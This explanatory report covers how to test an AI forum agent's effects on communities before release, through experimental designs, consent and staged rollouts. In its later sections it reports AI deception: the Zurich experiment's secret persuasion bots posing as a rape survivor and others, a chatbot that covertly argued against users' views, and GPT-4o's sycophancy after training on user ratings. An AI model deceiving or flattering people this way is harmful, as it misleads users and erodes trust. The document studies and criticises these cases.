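An effect can also spread from one group to another through shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem in recommendation systems. If a system shows some users more recent posts, they generate more data about recent posts, and a shared system learns from that data what to recommend to everyone else. A company comparing two versions of its forum agent would have the same problem if both versions learned from every forum.

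Results can also be misread when people join or leave after the agent arrives. If the agent drives away blunt members, a forum's average civility may rise even though no individual has become more polite. To distinguish this real change in the forum from a change in people's behaviour, the company can list the members before it assigns the forums and follow those people, including any who leave, while also measuring each forum as a whole.

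### Varying the share of members with the agent

Comparing forums with and without the agent measures its total effect, but can't separate the direct effect from the spillover effect. To separate them, the company can use a randomised saturation design. It randomly assigns each forum a share of members who will get the agent, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly chooses those members. In the 50% forums, the difference between members with and without the agent is the direct effect. The difference between the members without it and members of the 0% forums is the spillover effect.

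*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a two-stage design of this kind in Honduras. Researchers randomly assigned villages to different doses of a health programme, then randomly chose which households would receive it. The programme was designed to work partly through community norms, so they could not rule out effects on households that did not receive it. They assumed that a household's outcome could depend on the share of treated households in its own village, but not on what happened in other villages.

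Intermediate shares of agents are worth testing because a group effect may not grow steadily as the share rises. In the tangram experiment, agreement was weakest when agents made up a third of the group, so a trial that tested only 0% and 75% would have missed the largest change. But each share added to a trial leaves fewer forums at the others. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, illustrate their tests with two groups at 60%, two at 20% and one at 0%. There are only six ways to assign the 60% and 20% labels to four groups, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. They also applied their methods to a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, which had few areas at each share, and found no significant evidence against the spillover hypotheses they tested.

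### When there are no separate groups

A large social network may have no separate forums to randomise, because chains of friends connect almost everyone. Ugander and colleagues propose dividing such a network into clusters of people with many ties to each other and randomising the clusters. The evaluator then compares people whose surroundings resemble full deployment (for example, because they and all their contacts have the agent) with people whose surroundings resemble no deployment.

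Randomising individuals would produce very few people who have the agent and whose contacts all have it too. If each person has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the agent, the chance that someone and all ten of their contacts get it is (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. If whole clusters are randomised instead, and these people all belong to just two clusters, the chance is 1 in 4. To correct for these unequal chances, the method weights each qualifying person by one over their probability of qualifying. With individual randomisation, one person could therefore count 2,048 times, and the result would depend heavily on who happened to qualify.

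Cluster randomisation reduces the bias from interference but doesn't remove it. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) shows this with a simple model, in which the total effect on a person is the sum of the separate effects of each person in the network, including themselves, getting the agent. Suppose a member loses 1 point of civility from having the agent and half a point for each of ten contacts who has it. The total effect is −1 − (10 × 0.5) = −6, but an A/B test measures only the member's own −1. If six of the ten contacts are in the member's cluster, cluster randomisation measures −1 − (6 × 0.5) = −4. In this model, clustering never increases the bias as long as all the effects point in the same direction.

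Ugander and colleagues' method also needs a correct assumption about how far influence reaches. Eckles and colleagues argue that looking only at immediate contacts is hard to justify when behaviour spreads from person to person. A member responds to what friends did last week, and those friends were responding to their own friends the week before, so after a few weeks the agent's influence could come from distant parts of the network. In their simulations, randomising clusters reduced error more than restricting the analysis to people with enough contacts in the same test group, because that restriction often made the estimates too imprecise.

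Cluster randomisation has nevertheless become standard on platforms where users influence each other, according to *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reduce the noise by averaging over only those people whose contacts are all in their own cluster. They then have to adjust the result because these people often differ from the rest of the network. For example, people with friends in many circles rarely qualify.

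### Switching the agent on and off

A company with only one forum could use the forum as its own control by running a switchback experiment, which turns the agent on and off at random times and compares the periods with and without it. This works if the forum quickly returns to its earlier state each time the agent is turned off. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) divides the total effect into an instantaneous effect and a carryover effect from earlier treatment. The carryover effect reaches its full size only after the treatment has been on for long enough.

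Norms are likely to have a large carryover effect. Suppose the forum's civility score moves towards 60 when the agent is on and towards 70 when it is off, covering a tenth of the remaining distance each week. Leaving the agent on would eventually lower the score by 10 points compared with leaving it off. But if the company alternates weekly, the score will settle at about 64.7 at the end of weeks with the agent and 65.3 at the end of weeks without it, so the company would measure a loss of only about half a point.

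The company could wait longer between switches and discard the data from soon after each one, called the burn-in period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) finds that this helps considerably. Under the paper's model, the error without burn-in shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. In the forum example, switching every 26 weeks and measuring at the end of each period would recover about 8.8 of the 10 points, but the company would get only four periods in two years.

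Repeatedly switching an agent on and off is a poor way to measure its total effect on a group's norms, because some changes may be permanent and no burn-in is long enough for those to wear off. A grower who has found another hobby won't return because the agent is off for a month, and newcomers who never learned to answer questions can't go back to doing so. Hemming and Taljaard advise against designs that switch groups back and forth where effects may carry over.

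### How many communities a trial needs

Randomising groups requires many more people, because members of the same group tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction. For groups of m people, the evaluator multiplies the sample size of an individually randomised trial by the design effect:

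design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Consider a trial that should detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the reduction in affective polarisation that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting it and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. With individual randomisation and no interference, each arm of the trial (the people with the agent, or those without) needs

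2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the company randomises communities of 100 people and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. Each arm then needs about 34,700 people, or 347 communities.

| People per community | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | People per arm | Communities per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
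| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 34,700 | 347 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 103,800 | 1,038 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.99 | 191,700 | 192 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50.95 | 888,700 | 889 |

Making each community ten times as large reduces the number of communities needed by less than half. Even if communities could be any size, each arm would need at least 174 of them at a correlation of 0.01, and 872 at 0.05. A company that can collect more data should therefore add communities before adding members to each one.

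The correlation matters so much that the company should estimate it from its forums' past records, since figures from other fields vary widely. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. A correlation of 0.10 would require over 1,800 communities of 100 people in each arm.

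Larger effects need much smaller trials, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations takes a hundredth of the sample needed for 0.03, or about four communities of 100 people per arm if the correlation within communities is 0.01. The formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few communities, so the company should add some. A company that mainly wants to rule out large harms could still run a trial of about this size.

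### Measuring before the agent arrives

Taking a baseline measurement before the agent arrives can reduce the number of communities the test needs. If some forums were already ruder than others, an evaluator who has measured the difference can adjust for it in the comparison. Rutterford and colleagues call the baseline value of the outcome arguably the strongest factor for reducing the intraclass correlation.

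Adjusting for communities' average scores at baseline multiplies the number of communities needed by about 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their average scores before and after. With r = 0.8, a trial needs about 125 communities per arm instead of 347.

Measuring the same people twice helps. In the example with 100 people per community and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, about half of the variation between community averages comes from which members are sampled. If the company surveyed different members each time, r could not be much above 0.5, and each arm would still need about 260 communities. Forum records are useful because the company can score months of old posts by the same members without surveying anyone.

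### What a null result from a few forums means

Suppose the company tries the agent on four forums, keeps four as controls, and finds no difference in average civility. If forum averages typically have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/4), or about 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10 to +10, so the result can't rule out a loss of nearly 10 points. A trial of this size would miss a true loss of 10 points about half the time. With twenty forums on each side, the interval would be about ±4 points.

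Four forums per arm is also the smallest number that can give a significant result in a test based only on the random assignment. There are 70 ways to divide eight forums equally, so if the agents had no effect, every forum in one arm would score higher than every forum in the other 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time. Hemming and Taljaard recommend corrections for trials with fewer than about 40 groups, because the usual methods can make their results look more certain than they are. The tangram experiment had only one group for each share of agents, so its data can't show how much groups with the same share vary.

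Before the trial, the company should decide how large a drop in civility would make it delay the release, perhaps 3 points. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in civility lies above −3. An interval from −10 to +10 fails, even though the estimate is zero.

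## Field experiments in real communities, and whose consent they need

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign a change within a setting that people already use, and measure what people do there. The company could run one by giving its agent to some gardening forums, chosen at random, and not to others. Real members would decide whether to answer, argue or leave, so the company would no longer have to rely on a model's predictions of what they would do. But the agent's posts would also reach members who never agreed to take part.

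### Who can change what

The company can run such an experiment in several ways, depending on whether it owns the forums. The table's first two columns draw on the typology by Condom-Tibau and colleagues, which compares what researchers can change and observe in each kind of experiment.

| Form | Who controls the change | Can it reveal a group-level effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the platform | The platform's staff, sometimes with researchers they invite | Yes, if they randomise whole communities |
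| Browser extension | Researchers, but only on the screens of people who install it | Rarely, because participants' friends see no change |
| Accounts that post, reply or give awards | Researchers, using the same features as any member | Yes, if the accounts are active enough and researchers compare whole communities |
| Open platform | Researchers, for the parts that outsiders can replace | Yes, if most of a community adopts the changed part |
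| Purpose-built site | Researchers, who build and run all of it | Yes, but only in new groups with no shared history |

Platforms can run the widest range of experiments because they can change anything for any number of users. Outside researchers need permission, which platforms rarely give. Open platforms partly remove this obstacle. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, anyone can write a new feed, app or moderation service, and users can adopt it without losing their account or contacts. Researchers don't need the platform's approval for each study, but they have to persuade each participant to switch, and they need considerable technical skill.

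A site built for a study, such as the forum where students discussed Thanksgiving, is a borderline case under the definition because people usually come to it for the study. Everyone there can consent in advance, but a group that has existed for four days has few norms for an agent to change.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate experiments on live platforms as weak on isolation, because people in different conditions influence each other. If the forum company randomises whole forums, members' influence on each other is part of what it wants to measure.

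### Six months of altered feeds

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested social media feeds rather than agents, but it is a good benchmark for the size and cost of a field experiment. Stray and colleagues recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election, a browser extension changed which posts most participants saw, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking.

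The researchers tested five algorithms. Two moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

Averaged over the five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group (p < 0.05). The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are with having friends from each party. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has grown in the United States every two and a half years. On its own, this change was not significant at the 5% level (95% confidence interval about −3.0 to +0.1).

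Stray and colleagues had registered ten primary outcomes, and the reduction in polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many. The estimates for all five algorithms pointed the same way, however, which suggests the effect is real. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X.

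The paper's abstract gives 9,386 participants, but the numbers listed for the control group and the five algorithms add up to 9,709. The larger figure includes everyone whose extension supplied data, while the smaller one includes only those who had also completed the first survey. Elsewhere the paper gives the larger figure as 9,701, and Stray and colleagues do not explain the difference of eight. The polarisation result rests on roughly 5,000 people, because only about 53% of participants answered a later survey. The share who answered was about the same in the treated and control groups, which makes it less likely that dropouts caused the effect.

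The researchers approached more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 per participant. More than 80% of the money went on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. At that price, recruiting the 69,400 people in the cluster-randomised trial with 347 communities per arm would cost nearly $3 million. A company that already runs forums would avoid most of this expense.

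### What a change for everyone might add

Almost nobody around a participant had an altered feed, and the control group saw hardly anything that came from the treatment. This makes the comparison clean, but the experiment doesn't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed together.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than the extension did. People who become less hostile tend to share less hostile posts, which their friends then see. If each person's change led to half as much change in others (R = 0.5 in the earlier calculation), the full effect would be twice the direct one. Journalists, politicians and other popular authors might write more constructively if constructive posts reached more readers. The extension also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

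This expectation is reasonable, but the experiment could not test it. People who post might instead learn to imitate compassion well enough to satisfy the classifier, and users who disliked the new feed might leave. Stray and colleagues also suggest that six months was long enough to capture equilibrium effects, because users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. That reasoning applies at most to individuals adjusting to their own feeds, and a platform where people who post and their audiences adjust to each other could take much longer to settle.

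### Earlier feed experiments, and a persuasive chatbot

Stray and colleagues compare their result with a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which also used a browser extension. That extension moved polarising posts down people's feeds on X for ten days, and the thermometer gap narrowed by 2.1 degrees. The two results are similar in size, although Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted about eighteen times as long.

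Meta and outside researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They tested showing posts in chronological order, reducing reshared posts, showing less content from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

One possible reason is that Meta's changes did not target hostility directly, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected polarising posts by their content. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding news reduced polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge about as much as moving outrage down the feed did. The effects of feeds may also be close to the limit of what such studies can detect. Three of the five algorithms in the Challenge had no significant effect on polarisation when analysed alone. A null result for one change to the feed therefore does not rule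 out a small real effect. None of these experiments changed the feeds of a whole community.

Chatbots can also have much smaller effects in daily use than in an arranged conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

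The forum company should therefore be cautious about laboratory results, which could overstate or understate an agent's effect. An agent that calms people in an arranged conversation may do much less among hundreds of other threads. However, each person in Kalla's experiment used the chatbot privately, while many members of a forum would read the same argument and could repeat it to each other.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

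The experiments described so far changed what participants saw on their own screens. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, instead used accounts that interacted with people on Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits. They selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users in 12 subreddits on subjects such as personal finance, books and science.

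In eight of the nine conditions, an account gave the author an award, a small badge that costs a dollar. The account appeared to belong to either a person or a bot, and its message either praised one quality of the author's (logic, empathy or moral integrity) or said the post had won a lottery. The ninth condition was a control group without awards. The same automated procedure ran both kinds of account, so any difference in their effects came from how the accounts were presented.

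Awards did not make people more active over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery posted less often than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009). Oda and colleagues also found little spillover in the votes and replies that recipients' later posts received. Some awards started private conversations, and people were much more likely to thank an apparent human than a bot.

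The drop after lottery awards is weak evidence. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values after finding mostly null results. They compared eight kinds of award with the control group, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Each condition had only about 270 people, whose activity on Reddit came in bursts, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. An earlier, larger experiment found that anonymous awards increased activity.

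Oda and colleagues suggest that users may be resilient to simple manipulation. Their results fit that view, but they are limited evidence about an agent that holds conversations. Other users could see the badge but not the message or who had sent it, so they had little to copy. The researchers considered having GPT-4 leave a public comment with each award, but its comments were too generic and repetitive, so they left effects on onlookers for another study. Each person also received only one award, so the experiment did not test whether a subreddit's norms would change if a bot rewarded certain posts every day for months.

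Average activity can also hide opposite reactions. *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* (Petrova, 2026) describes a four-week field experiment on Reddit in which perceived hostility led most people to stay silent but the most active ones to write more. The total number of posts might hardly change, so the forum company should report changes for quiet and active members separately.

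### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known field experiment with AI agents on Reddit is famous mainly because the researchers didn't ask the community for consent. It took place on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The subreddit had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

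Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post on Reddit's r/changemyview. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. Some comments were generic, some imitated the subreddit's style, and others were tailored to a user's age, gender and politics, which another model had guessed from the user's past posts.

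The accounts also used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent.

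The researchers reported success rates of 18% for personalised comments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for people. These rates can't be shares of all comments, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is only 7.7%. They may be shares of threads. The University of Lausanne says there were more than 1,000 threads, and an account could comment several times in each.

Each delta records one person's response to an argument, so counting deltas can't show effects on the community, such as whether members came to trust each other less, whether human debaters gave up because a bot had already made their point, or whether people argued differently in later threads. All the threads were in the same subreddit, so there was no similar community without the agents to compare it with.

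The moderators learned of the experiment only after data collection had ended. They told members in late April 2025 and complained to the university. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and declined the moderators' request to block publication.

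Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

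### Why individual consent is not enough

Stray and colleagues could ask every participant for consent, because each participant's extension changed only what that participant saw. A forum agent changes what all the members read. If 480 of a forum's 500 members agreed to a trial and 20 refused, the company could not run it without affecting those 20. Even if they could opt out of the agent's replies, they would still get fewer answers if other members began to answer less, as in the earlier example.

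Researchers can limit an experiment's effects to people who have consented. Condom-Tibau and colleagues sketch an experiment on Bluesky in which participants use a modified app that hides their new posts from everyone outside the study. This protects outsiders, but researchers then can't measure the spillovers that would reach them after a real release.

Disclosure may also change how people behave, whether they are told about the agent or the study. Labels affected choices in the partner-choice game but hardly changed contributions in the public goods game. If the forum agent will carry a label after release, a trial should label it too, because a hidden agent would be a different treatment. The company then has to worry only that members may behave differently because they know they are being studied. It could tell them that a study will run during the year without saying which months it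 will analyse or which outcomes it will compare.

Moderators are the obvious people to ask for permission, though it is less clear how far they can decide for members. They know the community, enforce the rules that members joined under and will have to deal with the consequences. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst defends their role. But their refusal carries more weight than their approval, because members lose little if a trial is turned down, while approval exposes all of them to something they may not want. When Bevy's maintainers decided to allow AI-assisted code, some contributors felt that they had lost their place in the project. Moderators can also have their own reasons to approve a trial, since an agent that answers routine questions might save them work.

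### For and against secret tests

The best argument for secrecy is that some questions seem to require it. People who run covert influence campaigns don't announce their bots, so an experiment with labelled bots might underestimate what those campaigns can do. Defenders can also argue that the risk to each person is small, that users of r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, and that platforms routinely experiment on users without telling them. A company might point out that it could release its agent everywhere instead, which would affect far more people than a trial on twenty forums.

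The comparison with a full release is a good reason to run a trial first, but it doesn't justify hiding the trial. The argument about covert campaigns doesn't apply to the forum company, which plans to release an agent that members will recognise. Platforms commonly run undisclosed tests, but that doesn't show that the people affected would accept them.

Hurst objects that study participants provide a service, and that researchers owe them information about the risks, even low ones. The Zurich researchers apparently expected the moderators to refuse, which makes their case worse. If a community would probably say no, that is a reason to change the study or go elsewhere, not to avoid asking.

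The university's view that the risks were minimal is also open to the same criticism as per-response evaluation, that it overlooks harm to the group. Its response to the moderators gave trauma, a harm to individuals, as its example of a risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, was worried about the subreddit. If members can no longer trust that they are arguing with people, they have less reason to argue. Each comment might do little harm to its reader, but the discovery that there had been 1,783 of them damages the trust the whole forum depends on.

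Secrecy is also unreliable. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the Zurich accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Six months into the awards experiment, Reddit quietly restricted two of the accounts that Oda and colleagues were presenting as human. A company that relied on hidden agents could lose some of them halfway through a trial, and would then have trouble separating the effect of the agents from the effect of removing them.

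Some covert studies are more objectionable than others. Oda and colleagues also worked without informed consent, and they misled people about the accounts and the reasons for the awards. But they had ethical approval, excluded sensitive topics and gave people nothing more intrusive than a badge and a short message. They decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. The Zurich researchers, by contrast, profiled people and used accounts that told them lies about rape and race. An ethics committee should consider what the researchers hide, how personal the deception is and who will be harmed if it comes out.

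### Asking communities first

Researchers can be open with a community and still run a randomised trial. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies the subreddit had already taken part in. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also defends experiments of this kind if researchers conduct them openly.

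The forum company could ask each forum's moderators for permission and then hold a vote of the forum's members. It should then randomly choose which of the forums that agreed will get the agent, and use only the others that agreed as controls. It should promise the control forums that they will get the agent later if the trial goes well.

The result would still apply only to forums like those that agreed. Suppose 30 of 60 forums vote yes, and the agent would lower civility by 2 points on those forums and by 8 on the others, whose members already dislike AI. The trial would correctly measure a loss of 2 points, but releasing the agent to all 60 forums would lower civility by an average of 5. The company can avoid this mistake by also holding a vote before the full release and giving the agent only to forums that want it.

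Votes have limits as a form of consent. A majority of those who vote may be a small part of the membership, and people who read without an account usually can't vote. Active members may outvote the newcomers and quiet members who have the most to lose. The company could require a large majority and a minimum turnout, tell members what might go wrong, and let the forum vote again during the trial. Even then, the outvoted minority would not get to consent individually, as participants in a medical trial would expect to. Relying on a vote is easier to justify for a labelled gardening assistant than for an agent that argues about politics or asks about people's health.

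Opt-in forums come closer to individual consent. The company could open new gardening forums only for people who agree to a trial, and add the agent to a random half of them. Members could leave without losing a community they had belonged to for years. But members of a new forum would have no old norms to defend, and people who sign up for an experiment are probably more comfortable with AI than most. The forums would have to run for months before norms could form and then drift.

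If a study depends on some secrecy, researchers can ask for consent to the kind of secrecy involved. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would ever accept deceptive posts for research that might help their community. A forum could agree, for example, that some unlabelled agents may post at undisclosed times over the next year, on harmless topics and without invented identities. The reader suspected that most members of r/changemyview would have refused even this, but thought the researchers could have asked.

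Debriefing, in which researchers explain the study to participants afterwards, can correct false beliefs and let people withdraw their data, but it can't replace permission. It also has to reach the participants. Oda and colleagues planned a public post on Reddit instead of private messages, because they thought people would be unlikely to remember a single award by the time a message arrived. Many award recipients will probably never see such a post. The forum company could message every member and pin an explanation to the top of each forum. The news might change how members treat each other, so the company should take its main measurements before the debriefing and repeat them a few weeks later.

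## Staged rollouts and the decision to stop a release

After a successful field experiment, the company can use a staged rollout, releasing the agent to a growing share of users or communities and deciding at each stage whether to continue, pause or withdraw. This still counts as testing before release, because most people have not yet encountered the agent and the company can withdraw it from those who have. However, the rollout is a test only if bad results would lead the company to pause it or withdraw the agent.

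Withdrawing the agent may not undo the changes it caused, so the early stages have to be small enough that the company could accept any damage as permanent.

### One per cent of users or one per cent of forums

Suppose the company runs 2,000 gardening forums with 500 members each, and wants to start with 1% of its million members. It could choose 10,000 members at random, about five per forum, and let the agent answer only their questions. Or it could choose 20 forums and let the agent answer everyone there. Each forum gets 100 questions a month.

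| | 1% of members on every forum | Every member on 1% of forums |
|---|---|---|
| People with the agent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forums where the agent is active | Nearly all 2,000 | 20 |
| Questions it answers per month on each of those forums | About 1 | 100 |
| Forums that resemble the final deployment | 0 | 20 |

Releasing an agent to a few users in every forum is a good way to find faults that affect individuals, such as crashes or insulting replies, but it can miss effects on the forums themselves. When 1% of members have the agent, a retired grower who finds 99 open questions instead of 100 has no reason to leave. The company then raises the share to 10% and then to 50% in all the forums at once, so by the time growers start to leave, no forum without the agent remains for comparison.

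Releasing the agent to everyone on 20 forums creates groups like those in the final deployment and leaves the other 1,980 forums unchanged. It also concentrates the risk on 10,000 people in the same 20 communities, which is one more reason to use only forums that have agreed. For other products, the company should release to whole groups of people who affect each other. That group might be a workplace for OpenAI's dots, or a city for an assistant that books restaurants.

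### A rollout for the forum agent

Suppose 120 forums agree to take part. The company sorts them into 20 sets of six, matched on size, civility and the share of newcomers who return. It then randomly chooses one forum in each set to get the agent and keeps the other five as controls.

Using five controls for each treated forum instead of one makes the test more precise without exposing anyone else to the agent. Under the earlier assumptions, average civility varies between forums with a standard deviation of 6 points, scores before and after correlate at 0.8, and the company will not accept a loss of 3 points. With 20 treated forums and 20 controls, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±2.3 points, and a harmless agent would pass about 73% of the time. With 100 controls, the interval would narrow to about ±1.7 points, and a harmless agent would pass about 92% of the time. Measuring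 small effects would still require hundreds of treated communities.

| Stage | Forums with the agent | New questions the agent may answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | 6 months |
| Low activity | 20 | 10% | 1 month |
| Medium activity | 20 | One third | 3 months |
| Full activity | 20 | All | 6 months |
| Partial removal | 10 | All | 3 months |
| Wider release | 200 | All | 6 months |

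The low-activity stage can reveal gross failures. The decision about wider release should rest on the full-activity stage, however, because the apparent effect in the tangram experiment reversed when the share of agents went from 12.5% to 33.3%.

Before the agent arrives, the company decides which outcomes to measure and the largest decline it would accept in each. It might choose civility, the number of replies that members write to newcomers, the share of newcomers who post again, and the share of members who think that anyone who knows an answer should give it. It also names the subgroups it will check, such as members who opt out of the agent's replies. Requiring the agent to pass on every outcome protects members but makes the test harder to pass. A harmless agent with a 92% chance of passing on each of four independent outcomes would pass all four only about 72% of the time.

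**Waiting time.** In the earlier example, a forum's civility moves a tenth of the remaining distance to its new level each week, so 34% of the eventual change appears after four weeks, 75% after 13 weeks and 94% after 26. An eventual loss of 8 points would measure 2.8 points after four weeks, just inside the limit. The company should therefore judge the full-activity stage on its last month, and extend the stage if the gap between treated and control forums is still growing.

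**Stopping rule.** The company can check for harm every month. It would pause the rollout if the estimated loss on any outcome exceeded its limit, and withdraw the agent if the whole confidence interval did. Frequent checks raise more false alarms. Five looks at accumulating data, each at the usual 5% level, give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. This is tolerable because a false alarm only delays the rollout, while passing a harmful agent could harm hundreds of forums. The company should judge success only once, at the end of the stage. If it could declare success in the first month that the agent passed, a harmful agent would have several chances to pass, some of them before slow harms had appeared.

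Moderators should also be able to switch the agent off on their own forum without having to prove anything. If three of the 20 do so, the company pauses the agent everywhere and finds out why. This gives the company some protection against harms it did not think to measure.

After six months of full activity, the company removes the agent from ten of the 20 forums, chosen at random. If members' replies and expectations return to the level of the control forums, withdrawing the agent later would probably reverse its effects too. If they don't, the next stage would expose 200 forums to a lasting change, so the company should want much stronger evidence of benefit first. Removal can also reveal a dependence that nobody could see while the agent was running. For example, members may have forgotten how to run the forum without help.

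### Alibaba's 17-day trial

This plan takes just over two years. Companies usually move faster, as Alibaba did with a customer-service agent on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial, in which Alibaba randomised 647 workers by employee ID in August 2024. After a 14-day baseline period, 302 of them supervised the agent on standard problems and handled all other chats themselves, while 345 worked without it. The day after the 17-day trial ended, Alibaba began giving the agent to all workers.

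The average chat became 3.2% shorter, with no significant overall change in customers' ratings or in how many came back about the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale in the 5.8% of chats that the agent was eligible to handle. They rose by 0.09 points in the other chats, apparently because workers switched away from those chats less often, so the agent also affected customers it never served.

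Alibaba could have observed few other group outcomes. The workers were gig workers who resolved chats alone from home, so there were no teams whose norms might change. Alibaba could still have compared how evenly chats or earnings were spread among workers with and without the agent, and surveyed workers about what they expected of each other. When the monitoring software transferred a customer whom the agent had already frustrated, workers wrote about 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. They may have judged the chats with frustrated customers harder to rescue, but low effort with such customers could also become a norm.

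The trial could not have detected effects on the whole platform, such as a shorter queue or less hiring, because both groups of workers drew on the same pool of customers. It also lasted only 17 days. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an agent may gradually lose their skills, which so short a trial would hardly show. At the pace of change in the invented forum, 23% of an eventual change would have appeared by day 17.

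One of the trial's own measures was still incomplete when the wider rollout began. A customer counted as returning if they made contact again within seven days, so Alibaba could not yet know how many customers from the week before the rollout would return.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A longer trial doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

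Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

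The users' approval was poor evidence because the update had been trained partly on users' approval. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Similarly, if the forum company trains its agent to earn thanks from members, it can't use the number of thanks as evidence that the agent is good for the forum.

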